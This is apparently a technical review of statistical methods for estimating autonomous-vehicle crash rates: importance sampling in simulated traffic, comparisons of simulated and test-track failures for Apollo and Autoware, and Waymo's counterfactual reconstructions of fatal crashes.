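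In these experiments the simulator altered fewer than 2% of the moves made by nearby cars. The researchers justify the focus on one car by noting that crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018. They also mix the dangerous choice of move with the ordinary one. With an even mix, no move becomes less than half as likely as in ordinary traffic, so no single decision can more than double the weight.

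The chance that a move leads to a crash depends on the car under test, whose software the testers treat as a black box. They therefore calculate that chance with a stand-in, a simple model of how a driver follows other cars and changes lanes. This is a weakness because if the real software has a fault that the stand-in lacks, the traffic isn't altered to provoke it, and the fault can be missed like the overlooked half in the example above.

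### Dense reinforcement learning

In the 2023 work, a neural network sets the probability that the chosen car will make its dangerous move at each critical moment. Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn a higher numerical reward. They derived the reward from the variance of the crash estimate, so a higher reward means fewer runs are needed for the same precision.

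Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task. For most of a run, nothing the other drivers could do would cause a crash within the next second, yet the algorithm still trains on those moments, which add mostly noise. *Dense* reinforcement learning deletes them from the training data and joins the critical moments as if they were consecutive. The team compared the two methods on a simpler task, where a network steered the eight nearest cars to cause as many crashes as possible. The dense version discarded 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of time steps. It learned to cause more crashes, while the ordinary version, with the same settings, made no progress. Feng and colleagues prove that the deletion leaves the average training update unchanged. Under an assumption they consider reasonable early in training, the variance of the updates falls in proportion to the share of moments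 deleted.

Training can still go wrong in the way described above. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. A crash with a large weight adds to the variance, so the network could improve its score by avoiding such crashes. The underestimate disappeared when the team instead collected training data from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move at critical moments.

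### How much faster the tests became

The simulated experiments tested two driving models, AV-I and AV-II, not a complete driving system. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% on either side of the estimate. The last two rows are for a real car, and nobody drove the ordinary laps they list.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Reduction |
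|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre motorway, AV-I crashed in 0.32% of altered runs and in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of ordinary ones, so the average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. At a crash rate of 0.32%, 91,000 altered runs contain about 290 crashes. With equal weights, 30 crashes would have given the same precision, so the method needed about ten times as many crashes because its weights were uneven, even when it worked well.

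Feng and colleagues checked for bias by running AV-I in 234 million ordinary runs and about 3 million altered ones. After weighting, the rates of each crash type, the speeds at impact and the distances in near misses all agreed within the precision of the test. However, 234 million runs at that crash rate contain only about 37 crashes, so the total crash rate from ordinary traffic is uncertain by about 27% either way, and the rates for single crash types are more uncertain still. The check rules out a large error in the method but could not have detected a bias of 10% or 20%.

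### A real car in virtual traffic

For the track tests, the team used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and through the streets of Mcity, the university's test facility. Both tracks were empty, and the traffic came from *augmented reality*. The car radios its position to the simulator, which places a copy of it among virtual vehicles, calculates their next moves and radios their positions back. The average delay is 33 milliseconds. Autoware plans a path as if the virtual vehicles were there, and the real car steers and brakes to follow it. A crash is an overlap between the real car and a virtual one, so it does no damage.

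This setup uses the car's real motion and onboard computer but does not test its perception. The researchers inserted virtual vehicles into the camera images, but Autoware took the vehicles' positions from the radio messages.

The track results should also be read differently from the simulated ones. Even with the altered traffic, the team expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so it replaced its data-based drivers with a simplified model. The reduction of more than 100,000 times applies only to that model. The stated precision could be reached in 117 laps only if at least one lap in five ended in a virtual crash. A sample this small also offers little protection against a rare crash with a large weight.

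### Are the simulated drivers realistic when it matters?

Feng and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if its average agrees with their simulation of ordinary traffic. Importance sampling can't show whether that simulation agrees with real traffic, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting any mismatch. If the model makes a certain reckless cut-in half as common as it really is, every crash that follows from it gets half the weight it should. If a crash takes two such moves in a row and the model halves the probability of each, the crash gets a quarter of the weight it should.

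The simulated drivers in the 2021 work were modelled on recordings from instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, limited to dry motorways in daylight. For each traffic situation, Feng and colleagues counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions (31 rates of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side). An action that nobody took in the recordings gets a probability of zero, and no weighting can make it occur in the simulation. The simulated drivers also choose independently of each other once a second, though real drivers in a dangerous situation watch what the others are doing. Over 20,000 km of simulated driving, speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. The researchers cite a rate of about one crash per 770,000 km for American drivers on motorways, so this comparison was a check on uneventful driving.

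*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, offers the strongest evidence about dangerous moments. The researchers recorded traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor and trained a neural network to predict every vehicle's next move. On its own, such a network causes far too many crashes, because almost all of its training data show normal driving. The researchers added a second network that pushes two vehicles apart when they are about to collide, and a filter that lets a certain share of collisions happen anyway. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout.

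That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since Yan and colleagues adjusted the filter until the crash rate and the mix of crash types matched police records. They did not adjust it to fit crash severity, the distances between vehicles in near misses, or the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, so the close match with real distributions on these measures is more informative. But all these results come from the roundabout that supplied the training data. The network that pushes vehicles apart also learned from a hand-written rule, in which vehicles repel each other like magnets, rather than from recordings of people swerving or braking, so the simulation is least like human driving in the last moment before a collision.

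The group's latest simulator, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts from the causes of crashes. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crash types match real ones. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The companion paper on results presents this as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but the researchers had again used crash statistics to fit it.

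Fitting crash statistics also doesn't determine why the simulated drivers crash. A driver who never noticed the other car keeps going at full speed, while one who noticed it but misjudged the gap will probably brake late. A model with only the first kind of mistake can produce the right number of crashes between human drivers but the wrong number for a driverless car, which may handle one kind well and the other badly. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around driverless cars, as the Waymo cut-in data suggest they do.

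Other researchers have used records of real crashes. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) found that a standard predictor of driver behaviour under-represented rare, dangerous cases because it kept only the six most likely patterns. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also builds its scenarios from crash records, and treats realistic behaviour and traffic scenes as critical to a reliable evaluation. Crash records help in modelling the form of dangerous moves, but they can't supply the weights by themselves because they leave out the times when the same mistake did no harm.

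### Autoware's crash rate

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a complete driving system, Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with the positions of other road users supplied to it directly. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions.

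The 2023 track tests had suggested a very different crash rate for the older Autoware, little more than one crash per million laps of Mcity, based on the 21 million ordinary laps in the table. The software, the route and the traffic model had all changed by 2026, so comparing the two estimates does not show which is closer to reality. The gap between them does suggest that a crash rate means little unless the reader knows which traffic model was used to estimate it.

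The new crash rate is also so high that it is an easy test of the method. At one crash every 330 miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes, enough for the precision used in the table. Importance sampling becomes necessary when a system is nearly as safe as a human driver, and an error in the traffic model then matters much more than it does when crash rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

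The faults that the laps exposed are easier to trust than the rate. In one, a car edging into a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path, and Autoware then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. In another, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic signals when predicting other cars' paths. The software's manual already listed this limitation. Autoware also failed to slow down for drivers who were clearly about to take its right of way, which caused several crashes.

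Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn against judging a test by the number of faults it finds. They cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing those would hardly make a system safer. Weights help avoid this mistake, because their sum for one kind of crash shows how much it adds to the total rate. Feng and colleagues (2021) suggested giving developers runs with small weights as examples to study. These may well be the most revealing failures, but the ones with large weights are more urgent to repair.

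Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware 14 separate tests of single skills, not weighted by frequency. Passing a test requires no collision in any of its cases, and Autoware passed six. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk, and it had a collision in 2.6% of unprotected left turns. The researchers attach 95% confidence to a pass. The cut-in test used 36 cases. If these had been drawn at random, a result with no failures would still allow a failure probability of up to 8% at that confidence level. The researchers make a stronger claim because they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The roundabout fault they found is a counterexample, since it appeared only when the two cars were in one particular relative position.

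On the physical Mcity track, a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove several laps in virtual traffic, again without using its own perception. Liu and colleagues describe the crashes as consistent with the simulation but give no count or rate to compare. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, which had to use its own cameras to avoid a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases. Even if those cases had been randomly sampled from such situations, ten passes would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

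## Simulated driving failures repeated on a test track

The Michigan team's crash rates came from simulation, and its few laps on a physical track gave no count to compare with them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues made such a comparison on a small scale in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They searched in simulation for situations in which driving software endangers a pedestrian, then staged some of them with a real car and a dummy. The simulation results were a useful guide to where the real car would fail, but the experiment was far too small to show how often the real car would fail in situations that the software had passed in simulation.

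### A pedestrian who hesitates

The researchers came from two University of California campuses, the motoring association AAA and the electronics company LG. They tested Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 seconds).

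The team wrote this scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing a distribution of situations. The Scenic program gives each of the three numbers a range in which all values are equally likely. A companion tool, VerifAI, draws values from these ranges, runs each test in a simulator and checks the result against a safety rule. The simulator, LG's LGSVL, fed Apollo artificial sensor data, so these tests, unlike the Michigan experiments, included perception. Its virtual streets reproduced part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, using laser scans and photographs detailed enough to show cracks in the road.

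The safety rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its sides, so a run can break the rule without a collision. VerifAI ran 1,294 tests, and 2% of them, or about 26, broke the rule. The failures did not follow a simple pattern in the three numbers, and Fremont and colleagues doubt that a few hand-picked tests would have shown where they were.

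### Seven tests on the track

The team chose seven of the simulated tests to repeat at GoMentum. Two had failed (F1 and F2), three had passed but had timings close to those of failed tests (M1 to M3), and two had passed with timings close to those of other passing tests (S1 and S2). Some other failures, in which the pedestrian started late, were too hard to stage with the equipment available.

On the track, a Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo with a real laser scanner, and a motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so someone set a timer when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half day for about 25 runs.

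| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

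Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, five or more of the six unsafe runs would fall in F1 and F2 by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats repeats of the same test as independent, but the simulation clearly helped the team find dangerous situations.

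The 62.5% figure is very imprecise. It comes from five out of eight repeats, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91%. Those repeats also covered only two tests, both from the same cluster of failures, so they are weak evidence about the other two dozen failures.

M3 is the most worrying result. The closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run, a very near miss. M3 had passed in simulation by a wider margin than S1, one of the supposedly safe tests. It was marked as doubtful because tests with similar timings had failed.

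### Why the car failed

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to look for the causes of the unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car braked at first, then crept forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. In another run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four, including the one in M3, were planning failures in which Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. The researchers give causes only for the track runs, so we don't know whether F1 and F2 failed for the same reasons in simulation.

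They also tried to find out how much of the disagreement came from staging the tests imperfectly. They simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timings from the recordings. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point (the measure combines errors in place and time), and by about one on average over the whole run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

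The five repeats also differed by 1 to 4 metres or seconds at the worst point, although their settings were identical. LGSVL always behaves the same way, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. One simulated run therefore shows only one way the software might behave. M3 might also have failed in simulation if the team had run it more often, so part of the apparent reality gap may be due to chance.

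### The corrected failure rate

These results can be turned into a formula for correcting a simulated failure rate. Let *p* be the share of simulated runs that fail, in a sample that matches real use. Let *a* be the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and *b* the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Every real failure belongs to a test that either failed or passed in simulation, so

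real failure rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

The first term counts the real failures that simulation found, and the second counts those it missed, which create false confidence. Suppose *p* = 0.001, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.0005. The real failure rate is then 0.0006 + 0.0005 = 0.0011, close to the simulated rate, but simulation has missed 45% of the real failures. Only one simulated pass in 2,000 is wrong, but the missed share is large because there are 999 passes for every simulated failure.

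The second term also limits how much developers can lower the real failure rate by reducing simulated failures. If they cut *p* tenfold to 0.0001 and *b* stays the same, the real rate falls only from 0.0011 to 0.00056. A simulated crash rate such as the Michigan team's is a value of *p*, and for a very safe system it may be smaller than *b*.

Fremont's figures show how much the real failure rate depends on *b*. With *p* = 0.02, *a* = 5/8 and *b* = 1/15, it is 0.0125 + 0.065, or about 8%, four times the simulated rate. Most of that comes from a single near miss. One failure in 15 is compatible with a true *b* between 0.2% and 32%, and that uncertainty alone would put the second term anywhere between 0.2% and 31%. The estimate is also biased, because the team chose three of its five passing tests from near the failures, where false confidence is probably more common.

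Measuring *a* takes much less work. About 90 repeats of randomly chosen failed tests are enough to estimate a value near 0.6 to within ten percentage points. In the example with *p* = 0.001, an error of that size changes the real rate by only 0.0001. To show with 95% confidence that *b* is below 0.0005, testers need 3/0.0005 = 6,000 repeats of passed tests with no failures. At 25 runs a day, the pace at GoMentum, eight people would need 240 working days to do this for one pedestrian at one corner.

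Testers also have more immediate reasons to repeat failures. Repeating a simulated failure on the track either confirms a fault that engineers can fix or exposes a false alarm that they can ignore, whereas repeating a pass nearly always produces another pass. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes staging scenarios in the real world as costly, hard to scale up and sometimes dangerous. It therefore makes sense for engineers looking for faults to use their track time on failures, but an assessor who wants a failure rate needs to repeat passes as well.

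Testers could reduce the cost by repeating a larger share of the passes that seem doubtful and weighting the results by how common such passes are, as in importance sampling. This works only if testers can tell which passes are doubtful. M3 suggests that a comfortable margin in the simulated run is not enough to rule a test out.

### Comparing the totals instead

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require matching individual tests. It starts from the *probability of failure per scenario*, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. This probability is the earlier risk sum without severity, where each scenario type's exposure is its share of all those scenarios.

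Zhao and colleagues first use this quantity to ask whether testers remove more risk by sampling scenarios at random, as ordinary driving does, or by dividing tests equally among scenario types. Suppose one fault causes failures with overall probability *q*, and developers repair it completely once they see it. After *t* random scenarios, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ, the original risk times the chance that the fault is still undiscovered. If testers instead divide the *t* tests equally among *n* types, and the fault causes failures in only one type, with probability *d* in each test of that type, the expected failure probability is q(1 − d)^(t/n).

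Whether to divide tests equally among scenario types or sample scenarios at random depends on how common the faulty type is. With 10,000 tests and 100 types, suppose a fault causes failure in 1% of one type's scenarios. Equal shares give that type 100 tests, which have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up 0.1% of driving, random sampling includes it only about ten times and has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 10% of driving, random sampling includes it about 1,000 times and almost certainly finds the fault. With *n* types, equal shares work better for those that make up less than 1/*n* of driving, which is 1% in this example.

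Zhao and colleagues link simulated and real results by estimating the probability of failure per scenario separately from each set of results. Their criterion, *risk estimation fidelity*, requires the two estimates to lie within a chosen tolerance of each other with a chosen level of confidence. The difference between the estimates comes from sampling error in each set of runs and from the simulator's bias, which more runs cannot reduce.

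In an invented example, 17 of 500 real scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, 58 of 2,000 runs end in a near miss (2.9%), and the simulator just passes. The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

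That interval applies only to the simulator, and it doesn't include the 3.4% measured on the road. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with values from about 1.8% to 5%, and the simulated runs can narrow that range only if separate evidence shows that the simulator's bias is small. Zhao and colleagues say this evidence would have to come from the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development. It would be combined with the test results in a Bayesian argument, which they leave to future work.

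The method is also weak when failures are rare. A system that fails once in 1,000 scenarios would probably have no failures in 500 real ones, and a simulator that never produces a failure would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that close estimates can also come from very different failures, as in the example with *a* = 0.6. The criterion currently penalises missed hazards and false alarms equally, and they suggest penalising missed hazards more.

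### Simulators can err in either direction

A team that can't measure *b* has reason to be careful about using a value from someone else's experiment, because the same simulator can understate failures in one kind of test and overstate them in another. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports tests of three lane-keeping neural networks on a small electric car, one-sixteenth of full size, and on a simulated copy of it. Ordinary corruptions of the camera images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car than in simulation. Adversarial changes to the images, which an attacker designs to fool the network, caused more failures in simulation.

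The real and simulated cars took statistically different paths along the track, even though their steering commands were statistically indistinguishable. An open-loop comparison of commands would have missed this difference. Stocco and colleagues also found that the networks' own uncertainty, measured in simulation, could be used to halve the number of physical tests, so it may help identify doubtful passes. The experiment had no traffic or pedestrians, and the researchers had to estimate the real car's lane position from camera images. The results may not carry over to full-size cars.

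*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured *b*, which it calls the "False Clearance Risk", directly for a much simpler system: home lights operated by language-model agents and fixed command sequences. In 240 trials that had all passed in simulation, a camera in the real room recorded 42 failures, or 17.5% (roughly 13% to 23% at 95% confidence). These failures lasted less than a second, which hardly matters for a lamp but would matter a great deal for brakes. In one set of trials, for example, the lamp was still on a tenth of a second after the command to switch it off, but later checks found it off as intended. The value of *b* therefore depends on what the pass rule requires and when testers check it.

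Running the same tests in another simulator is cheaper than going to a track. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the same driver-assistance system got different results in different simulators, and the simulators also differed from reality. Disagreement between simulators shows that at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake. When Zhan and colleagues replayed their recorded light trials against a second simulator, it never disagreed with the first in the cases both covered, and only the camera revealed the failures.

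Physical measurements can also show which part of a simulator is wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes how engineers used simulation to choose safe conditions for stunt driving, then tested a real vehicle in those conditions. The shapes of the real and simulated paths agreed without correction. The rotation rates agreed only after the engineers corrected for speed, because the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. The simulated body barely rolled even during sharp sideways accelerations, which is implausible and suggests that the simulated suspension was too stiff. A simulator with this fault could still be suitable for checking paths, but not for judging whether the vehicle might tip over.

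Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly considered some simulators adequate for testing planning or control but not perception. They said that reflections, shadows and sensor behaviour were among the things that are hard to reproduce.

### What 235 studies measure

Research on the reality gap could supply values of *a* and *b* for many systems, but few studies report the necessary results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 132 compare simulation with reality directly, though often using images or recorded data, without driving a car. Most commonly, studies measure sensors and perception (107 studies), such as how many objects a detector finds in real and synthetic images. Another 96 compare the driving system's behaviour, such as its speed or path. Only 34 measure safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight of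 these report rates of passing, failing or human takeover. Eight is probably an undercount, since the mapping lists the GoMentum experiment under collision rates, but even several times that number would be a small share of the field.

Of the 235 studies, 179 aim to make simulation more realistic, and 15 of those include no substantive test of whether their method worked. None of the 235 focuses on localization errors, even though Fremont and colleagues list a wrong starting position from satellite navigation as a possible cause of their discrepancies. In 80% of the studies, the researchers released no code, data or other material, so outsiders can't calculate the missing rates.

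Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of matched simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of passing and failing, with routine situations kept separate from borderline ones. For the GoMentum experiment, the four counts are:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Such a table is more useful than a single figure for agreement because it shows both *a* and *b* directly. Here the verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. But if failures are rare, a simulator that reports a pass on every test will agree with reality almost all the time, even though it detects no failures.

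The mapping covers peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018 and leaves out companies' internal reports. Manufacturers with large test fleets may well have better estimates of *b* than any in the literature.

### The same output from different evidence

Even a matching verdict may not be reliable if the software reached it differently in simulation. A network might steer correctly in both settings but rely on the lane markings on a real road and on some feature of the artificial sky in simulation. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, developed a way to look for such differences. For each image, an algorithm searches for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change show which parts of the image the output depends on. The researchers then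 compare maps of these pixels for a real photograph and its synthetic counterpart.

The experiment used 96 street photographs, ten synthetic versions of each and three perception networks, which gave 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of these (14.8%), the synthetic image and the network's output ranked as close to their references, but the maps ranked as very different. The same ranking rules would produce 13.5% if the two kinds of similarity were unrelated, so this percentage is not very informative by itself. The rank correlations between agreement in output and difference in evidence are more informative. They ranged from −0.14 to +0.22 for the three networks, which means the two were nearly unrelated and checking outputs reveals very little about whether the evidence is the same.

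A control experiment showed that the method can detect a real change in which part of the image a network uses. Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering network to get the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed with the original network equally well. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. It differed from the original network's map about twice as much as the second copy's map did.

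The method is less dependable for judging individual simulators. When the researchers computed the maps a different way, the results agreed well for the network that marks drivable road but hardly at all for the other two. They also worked with still images, so they could not test whether a change in evidence leads to more failures on the road. They recommend examining a simulated result more closely when there is a mismatch, but do not treat a match as proof that the system is safe.

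## Waymo: simulated crashes compared with the record on public roads

A large enough record of ordinary driving can test some of what a simulation predicts, though a day of track runs can't show how often a simulated pass is wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published simulated crash results in 2021 and 2022. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The types of crash that became rarer on those miles are broadly the ones the simulations suggested. The record can't yet confirm what the simulations imply about deaths, and collision counts, simulated or real, leave out the kind of fault behind Waymo's recent recalls.

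### Rebuilding the fatal crashes of one city

Waymo uses *counterfactual simulation*, which replays a real event with one thing changed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate which collisions would have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fatal crashes, replacing the human driver with Waymo's software.

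Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city that overlaps Waymo's first driverless service area. Records were available for 92, and one of these was excluded because the road had since changed too much. Counting only the first two parties to collide, the remaining 91 crashes involved 166 people or vehicles. The researchers dropped 56 that a Waymo car could not replace, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and another 19 on unmapped routes or on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes.

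An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where they existed, the cars' data recorders. Its engineers did not know that the work was for Waymo or how it would be used.

Each driver was either the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, or the *responder*, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left across another car's path is the initiator. Being the initiator does not imply legal fault.

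### Putting the software in the driver's place

Simply swapping the software in at the start of the recording would have produced meaningless successes. Suppose the human driver was 20 miles per hour over the limit. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so it would reach the junction late, after the other car had gone, and "avoid" the crash by accident of timing. For most two-party crashes, Scanlon and colleagues therefore lined up the two vehicles as follows:

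1. Take the reconstructed paths and remove any braking or swerving that the drivers did to avoid each other.
2. Extend the paths to find where and when the vehicles would have met.
3. Let Waymo's software drive the route with the other party absent, and time its start so that it reaches the same spot at the same moment.
4. Start the run again from far enough back that the other party is beyond the range of the sensors, this time with the other party present.

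The software was the version that Waymo intended for its driverless service in February 2021. It received simulated sensor data, with realistic range, field of view and delay. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result, though the five runs never differed in whether a collision occurred. Where they did not know when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried possible times at half-second intervals and again kept the worst result.

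In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's role, without hard braking or swerving. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%), made four less severe, and made no difference in the other three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score is the less informative of the two. Many of the human initiators had run a red light or drifted out of their lane, and software that does neither avoids the crash. The unprotected left turns were a harder test, because the software had to estimate whether a gap in traffic was large enough and could have been wrong. But a list of crashes caused by people leaves out any that only software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such failures to Waymo's other tests.

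The responder results are a better test of driving skill. The software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre, often because it had slowed gently as the other party began to move. The four collisions it made less severe all began with someone turning left in front of the Waymo car at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury in these four fell from 48% to 37%, from 29% to 12%, from 29% to 13%, and from 11% to 0.7%.

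If we treat the 39 cases as a sample of such crashes, 32 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 66% to 92%. That range does not account for errors in the reconstructions. At 40 miles per hour, a half-second error in the time the other driver began to turn shifts the approaching car's position by 9 metres. Scanlon and colleagues simulated only one version of each crash, and they report that some collisions were avoided by small margins.

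### Other road users who never react

In every run, the other party follows the reconstructed path and does nothing to avoid the Waymo car, even if the real driver braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because drivers often react before an impact. Calling it conservative is reasonable for the final seconds of a two-car conflict.

The police records seldom described the surrounding traffic, so most of it is missing from the simulation. The missing vehicles could have blocked the software's view of the turning car, obstructed a swerve, or hit the Waymo car from behind when it braked hard, so leaving them out makes the software's task easier.

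The assumption also holds constant decisions that people might have made differently. A driver who turned left in front of a speeding car might have waited for one keeping to the limit, or might have seen the slower car and gone sooner. Because the researchers timed each run to produce a conflict, the 82% applies only once a conflict exists. It doesn't measure how often a Waymo car would get into one, the exposure term in the risk sum.

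### An attentive driver for comparison

The 82% is also difficult to interpret because the Chandler sample includes only fatal crashes that the human responder failed to prevent. A different driver of ordinary skill, in the same position, would have avoided some of them too.

Waymo's answer was a model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). No real person drives like this all the time. The model's response time is a straight-line function of how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

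response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprising event to the point where it is unmistakable. Drivers respond faster when the ramp-up is short, as when a car lurches out of a driveway rather than edging out. Engineers fitted the line relating response time to ramp-up time using recordings of people who had their eyes on the road. Once the response time has passed, the simulated driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right in separate runs. The evaluators keep the best outcome, although a human would have to choose without knowing how each option would turn out.

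In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran this model in the 16 Chandler conflicts where Waymo's software had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 of the crashes, and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the serious-injury risk by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

Two crashes out of 16 are far too few to show that the software avoids more collisions than an attentive person would. More importantly, an attentive human could have achieved most of the emergency part of the original 82%. The comparison covers only the emergency, however. The model driver starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from the software's earlier caution.

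### Thirteen thousand tests before a launch

Waymo uses the same model driver to decide whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that preceded Waymo's driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests covered more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle.

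The scenarios came from police crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers, Waymo's own test driving, and a systematic list of the ways road users can cross paths. Staff acted out most of them on a closed track with real vehicles and dummies while a Waymo car recorded. Engineers could then shift the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording to turn a safe rehearsal into a near-collision. They built entirely artificial scenarios when a rehearsal would have been too dangerous or needed something the track lacked, such as a tram.

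Waymo added scenarios when it moved to a denser city. Its cars met groups of more than 20 pedestrians about 50 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the team staged people breaking out of a crowd into the road. It also staged someone jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

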